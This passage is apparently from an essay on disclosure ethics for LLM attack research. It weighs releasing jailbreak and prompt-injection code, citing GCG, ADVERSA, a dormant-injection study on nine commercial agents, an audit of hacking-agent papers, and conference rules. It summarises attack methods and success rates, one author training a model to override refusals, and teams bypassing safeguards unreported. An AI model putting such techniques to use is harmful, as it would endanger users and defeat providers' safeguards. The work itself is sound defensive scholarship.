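Lent and colleagues want researchers to release code when appropriate because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack and defenders may not. The argument for withholding code is that some attackers could not rebuild the attack at all, which seems true of most members of the criminal forums described earlier. But a single skilled criminal can rebuild an attack and sell it to the rest, which weakens the case for withholding code that many of them would buy.

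Language models can now rebuild much of the code from a paper, and this affects both arguments. Suppose 100 attackers would like to use a published attack. Without AI, only ten of them can rebuild the code, which takes them five days. A defender needs 20 days to rebuild it, test a product and block the attack, or two days if the code is public. With AI, 60 attackers can rebuild it in one day, and the defender needs four days without the code and one day with it. Multiplying the number of attackers by the days they have before the defender blocks the attack gives a rough measure of exposure:

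| | Code withheld | Code released |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 × 15 = 150 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| With AI | 60 × 3 = 180 | 100 × 1 = 100 |

With these invented numbers, AI turns a modest case for withholding into a strong case for release, mainly because a defender who has the code can now block the attack in one day instead of two. If the defender still needed two days with the code, releasing it would give 200 and withholding it 180, so the choice would hardly matter. The example assumes that the defender can block the attack. If nobody can, release does lasting harm by adding attackers.

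Rebuilt code is less useful to a researcher checking a paper than to a criminal. A criminal can try it on a target, and if it works, its differences from the original don't matter. If it fails for the researcher, the error could be in the original experiment or in the rebuilt code. Withholding code therefore makes mistakes harder to find, even if AI can rebuild it.

Commercial models may also refuse to help with attack research. In early tests reported in *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the author trained a model that would comply. Criminals and security staff can both use an open-weight model instead, but a busy company may not make the effort.

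As code becomes easier to rebuild, whether to publish the method matters more. A team that publishes a complete method and withholds only the code should assume that capable attackers will soon have the code too.

### Four teams and their reasons

The researchers who introduced GCG, the early automated attack, published their work in full in 2023. *ADVERSA* (March 2026) measured how well three leading models resisted repeated jailbreak attempts.

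In September 2026, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues described prompt injections that stay dormant until later in a conversation (*Defusing Explosive Prompts*). Two months later, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested defences for two small open-weight models and collected the attacks that defeated them (*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*).

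| Team | Public | On request | Warning to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG team | The research in full | Nothing further | Before publication |
| *ADVERSA* | Evaluation code, logs and an attacker model | Exact prompts | None |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Method and overall success rates | Attack generator and detector, for vetted researchers | Still under way at publication |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Method and results | Code and successful attacks | None mentioned; no live product tested |

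The GCG team gave two main reasons for full disclosure. The method was simple and resembled earlier work, so any dedicated group could have found it. And people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand, so the additional harm would be small for the time being. The team expected its printed examples to stop working after it warned the companies, but did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying problem.

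It also predicted that the risk would grow as models began to act on their own. This weakens the case for full release, because researchers can't take a method back when models become more powerful. Still, GCG remains useful to defenders, who use it as a standard test.

*ADVERSA* withheld its prompts because they could help attackers more than they would help research. But the released attacker model, which has 70 billion parameters, was built to write new prompts of the same kind, so withholding the old ones offers little protection against anyone who can run it. The experiment ran the model on four data-centre chips, which rules out most beginners but not a criminal who sells a service.

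The model succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three of them on the first attempt. That is too few conversations to show how useful it would be to an attacker. A skilled attacker could also have trained something similar, since the training took about ten hours on one chip. Even so, the reasons given for withholding the prompts apply at least as strongly to the model.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tried their attack 30 times on each of nine commercial AI agents. It succeeded in 43% to 83% of the trials, compared with at most 3% for an ordinary injection. They decided to keep the dataset, the attack generator and the product-specific details private until they had told every affected company and given it time to respond. After that, vetted researchers could ask for the generator and a detector.

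But they posted the preprint before they had finished warning the companies. It names all nine and explains the general form of the attack, though it contains no working attack on any named product. A capable attacker could have used that to start developing one before some of the companies had been warned.

Withholding the generator also has an unusual drawback, because defenders can use it to improve their detectors. Existing detectors had missed many of these injections. When the team retrained some of those detectors on examples from the generator, the attack's success rate in a test environment fell from 34.3% to about 8%. The team's own detector reduced it to 3%, at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless documents by mistake. Companies that make detectors should therefore get the generator early. The case for restricting the team's own detector is stronger, because the team did not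 test it against attackers who reword their instructions to avoid it.

Bayoumi and colleagues share their attacks because most public collections of jailbreaks target undefended models, which makes them a poor test of a defence. Only 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks got past the team's strongest defence on a model called Qwen, but an automated attacker with ten attempts defeated it on 45% of the harmful tasks.

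The team offers 664 attacks that defeated defended models, and argues that they would give criminals little extra help. The harmful tasks come from a public benchmark, and only 7% of the attacks that defeated a defended Qwen also worked on a Llama model behind the same defence. The published success rates imply that 486 of the 664 attacks were against Qwen, so about 34 of those also worked on Llama.

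The 7% is less reassuring than it looks, because the team replayed each attack only once and the study's main finding is that attackers do much better when they can try again. If every attack had an independent 7% chance on each replay, about half would succeed within ten tries, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. That estimate is probably too high, because some attacks may work often and others never. Llama was also the harder model to jailbreak under every defence in the study, so the test may understate how well attacks carry over to weaker models.

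In any case, the attacks don't have to carry over to do harm, because criminals can use the Qwen model they were written for.

If the attacks rarely work on a second model, they are also a weak test of that model. A developer would learn more by running the attack code against its own defence. The team's runs took about four minutes per harmful task on a consumer graphics card. The code may therefore be more useful to defenders than the list of attacks.

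Access on request is a sensible compromise, but how well it works depends on who answers the requests. Neither Bayoumi's nor Szczepaniak's ethics section explains how the team will check applicants. A strict check may exclude independent researchers and small firms, while a loose one offers little more protection than a public download. A researcher who changes jobs may also stop answering requests. A university or another lasting institution could hold the files and publish its criteria for sharing them.

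### What 54 papers on hacking agents reported

A thoughtful ethics statement may not be typical. Happe and Cito's audit of AI hacking agents gives a broader picture of what researchers report. The main artefact in this field is often close to a ready tool, since the agent itself carries out the attack.

Of the 54 papers, 37 discussed ethics, 20 of them in a separate section. Every paper named someone who would benefit. The most common benefit, in 39 papers, was relieving the shortage of security testers or making security testing more widely available. Only 24 papers mentioned both good and bad consequences, and only four explicitly weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead.

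The researchers were much better at preventing accidents during their experiments. In 49 papers, they described at least one precaution, such as isolating the agent from other computers or having a person approve its actions. These precautions protect the experiment, but a criminal who obtains the agent can remove them.

The release decisions were often hard to find. Researchers published code for 21 of the agents and printed attack prompts without the full code for another six. Only four papers said the researchers had withheld or restricted access to the code for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not say whether anyone could get the code. Some of these teams may have kept it private because of the danger, but others may not have prepared it for release.

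Of the teams that released code or prompts, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the others, so mentioning misuse was not a sign of caution about what to publish. Releasing material may make researchers think harder about misuse, or teams that have thought about misuse may consider release justified.

Mentioning misuse was not a good sign of protection either. Of the 31 papers that mentioned it, 24 reported no concrete measure against it, and 15 of those did not even offer general security advice. Happe and Cito counted a measure as concrete if the researchers reported a flaw, restricted access for security reasons or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Only eight of all 54 papers met that standard, and four of those did so only by withholding or restricting the release.

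None of the nine teams that bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling the provider. Happe and Cito think researchers now see bypassing safeguards as a routine step that is no longer worth reporting. They trace this habit to the field's two earliest influential papers, one of which they wrote.

Peer review does not seem to have made much difference to whether papers discussed ethics and misuse. Preprints did so about one and a half times as often as the published papers, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. Lent and colleagues had feared that practice outside peer review would be worse. This audit does not support that fear, at least among people who build hacking agents.

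Happe and Cito accept that they measured only what papers reported, and a paper may leave out precautions its authors took. But a reviewer usually has the same evidence as Happe and Cito, so if a paper doesn't mention a warning or a limit on access, the reviewer has no reason to assume there was one.

### A checklist that attack papers nearly always fail

Checklists can make researchers report these decisions. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for language research after surveying people in the field. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered misuse at least somewhat important to their research, but 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent it. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may do less to prevent it than these figures suggest.

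The checklist has eight questions, slightly shortened here:

1. Did you explain the intended use of the artefacts you created?
2. Could companies or governments use them for surveillance?
3. Could anyone use them for military purposes?
4. Could anyone use them to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could anyone use them to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
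6. Did you use resources from your institution or elsewhere to limit misuse?
7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse?
8. Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for misuse and approve them?

Lent and colleagues find this unhelpful for attack research because, they say, the answer to questions 3 to 5 will typically be yes. A reviewer therefore couldn't use those answers to tell a harmless demonstration from a dangerous tool.

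The checklist fits attack research badly because Kaffee and colleagues wrote it for work with an ordinary purpose. A translation program, for example, helps people read foreign text, but a government might also use it for surveillance. A jailbreak does the same thing for a researcher as for a criminal, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone could repurpose it for harm.

Questions 6 to 8 can still separate careful teams from careless ones, but they mostly concern the help a team received from its institution. An independent researcher, such as the one who wrote *ADVERSA*, would have to answer no to some of them however carefully he planned the release. Kaffee and colleagues intended the checklist only as a starting point for discussion. A more useful question for an attack paper is what an attacker could do with each artefact that they couldn't do before.

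Happe and Cito's own checklist comes closer to this. It asks researchers to describe concrete ways that people could abuse the work, explain the decision to publish, and either reduce each harm or list it as unresolved. It also asks them to consider how better models would change their assessment, tell the model's provider about any safeguards they bypassed, and advise defenders. Happe and Cito designed it for hacking agents, but most of it would work for jailbreaks and prompt injections too.

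### What conferences require

USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has the most demanding rules of the six conferences Happe and Cito compared for 2026. Every paper must have a titled ethics section that identifies the people affected, weighs benefits against harms and explains the decision to proceed. Researchers must describe how they reduced the harms or list those that remain. The requirements on misuse, ethics boards and coordinated disclosure apply only in some cases. The conference can reject papers that do not comply.

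The other five conferences can also reject papers on ethical grounds, but most require less. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section in every paper, ACM CCS refers researchers to the USENIX rules when ethical questions arise, and two give only a sentence or two of guidance. Most of the 54 hacking-agent papers would have broken the stricter rules, but most were written before those rules existed.

In 2023, Kaffee and colleagues reported that ACL, the leading association for language research, had adopted a general computing code of ethics, and that its conferences had recently made ethics statements mandatory. ACL and NeurIPS, a main machine learning conference, both had checklists for responsible research, but Kaffee and colleagues said neither covered malicious reuse. They wanted the conferences to add the paper's questions to these checklists.

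Even the USENIX rules leave a large gap for attack research, because a team could release a ready-made jailbreak tool, list criminal use as a remaining harm and still comply. Happe and Cito expect many researchers to satisfy the new rules by documenting dangers without reducing them. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the release and about advice for defenders. Reviewers can already ask these questions about any paper that justifies its release.

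### A worked review of four claims

Suppose a team submits a paper on a new jailbreak that works on two companies' chatbots and on an open-weight model. The team wants to publish the method, the code and 500 working prompts. Its ethics statement says that the technique was already known, that the work helps defence, that the team informed the developers, and that the experiments harmed no real users.

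If a team argues that its attack is already known, that has to be true of the artefact it wants to release. An earlier paper that describes the general idea does not give attackers 500 working prompts. The reviewer should ask for the closest public attack and its success rate on the same models. If the old jailbreak works on 10% of harmful requests and the new one works on 60%, releasing the new one gives attackers something they didn't have.

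The reviewer should also compare the ethics statement with the rest of the paper. The GCG team wrote that its methods had appeared before in similar forms, but also that its attack substantially advanced the state of the art. Both statements can be true, because a new combination of old methods may work much better than any of them alone. For the same reason, a team can't show that its attack is harmless by pointing out that the methods are old. If the attack adds nothing, it probably fails Rando's test of whether it teaches anything new about how models fail.

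A team that claims a release helps defence should name a defender, say what that defender will do, and explain which artefact they need to do it. Raising awareness justifies publishing the finding, but not necessarily the prompts. Szczepaniak and colleagues provide better evidence than most, because they measured how much existing detectors improved after training on their generator's output.

If the submission includes its own defence, the reviewer should ask how it performs against an attacker who adapts. In Bayoumi's tests on Llama, two simple defences performed about equally well against fixed prompts, which succeeded 8% and 7% of the time. Against an attacker with ten attempts, the first failed on 16.3% of the tasks and the second on 31.3%. The reviewer should also ask how the defence affects ordinary users. The team's strongest defence raised wrongful refusals from 8% to 25.6% on a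 set of harmless questions chosen to sound risky.

If a team reports that it informed the developers, the reviewer needs to know when it sent each warning, what the warning contained, how the company replied, and whether the attack still worked when the team tried it again. An email sent the day before submission is a weak basis for releasing prompts. If the work involves two companies and an open-weight model, the team should answer separately for each of the three, because the first company's fix doesn't protect the second company's users, and no warning can fix copies of the open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

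Peer review can reveal a flaw before the affected company has been warned. Lent and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a reviewer learns from an anonymous paper that software supported by the reviewer's employer has a serious flaw. Telling the employer could protect many users, but it would break the confidentiality of peer review. The problem doesn't arise if the researchers warn the company before they submit, so conferences have a good reason to require this. To keep the researchers anonymous, the organisers could check their correspondence with the company and tell reviewers only the dates and results.

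The claim that no real users were harmed is often the easiest to support. Szczepaniak and colleagues used their own accounts and invented data, and sent the stolen information only to a computer they controlled. Lent and colleagues praise a data reconstruction study that planted fake private details in the training data, which let the researchers measure the leak without exposing anyone. Reviewers should ask where the team ran its tests, whose data it used and what happened to the harmful answers. Tests over the public internet need extra care because an accident could affect outsiders.

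But this claim is about the experiment, and the prompts could harm people after publication even if the team produced them safely. A reviewer can accept the claim without treating it as a reason to release anything.

Suppose the team has confirmed that the first company fixed the flaw, but the second has had the report for only 30 days and has not replied. The reviewer could recommend accepting the paper on condition that the team waits until the second company's deadline has passed. The team could then publish the method, which other developers need to test their own models, and the code that scores the models' answers, which is of little use to attackers. It could share the code that generates attacks with developers and security teams first.

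The 500 prompts should stay private because they still work on the open-weight model, but an independent researcher should be able to inspect a sample to check the reported success rate. The team should state in the final paper who can request the rest, who will decide on requests, and when the team will reconsider keeping the prompts private.
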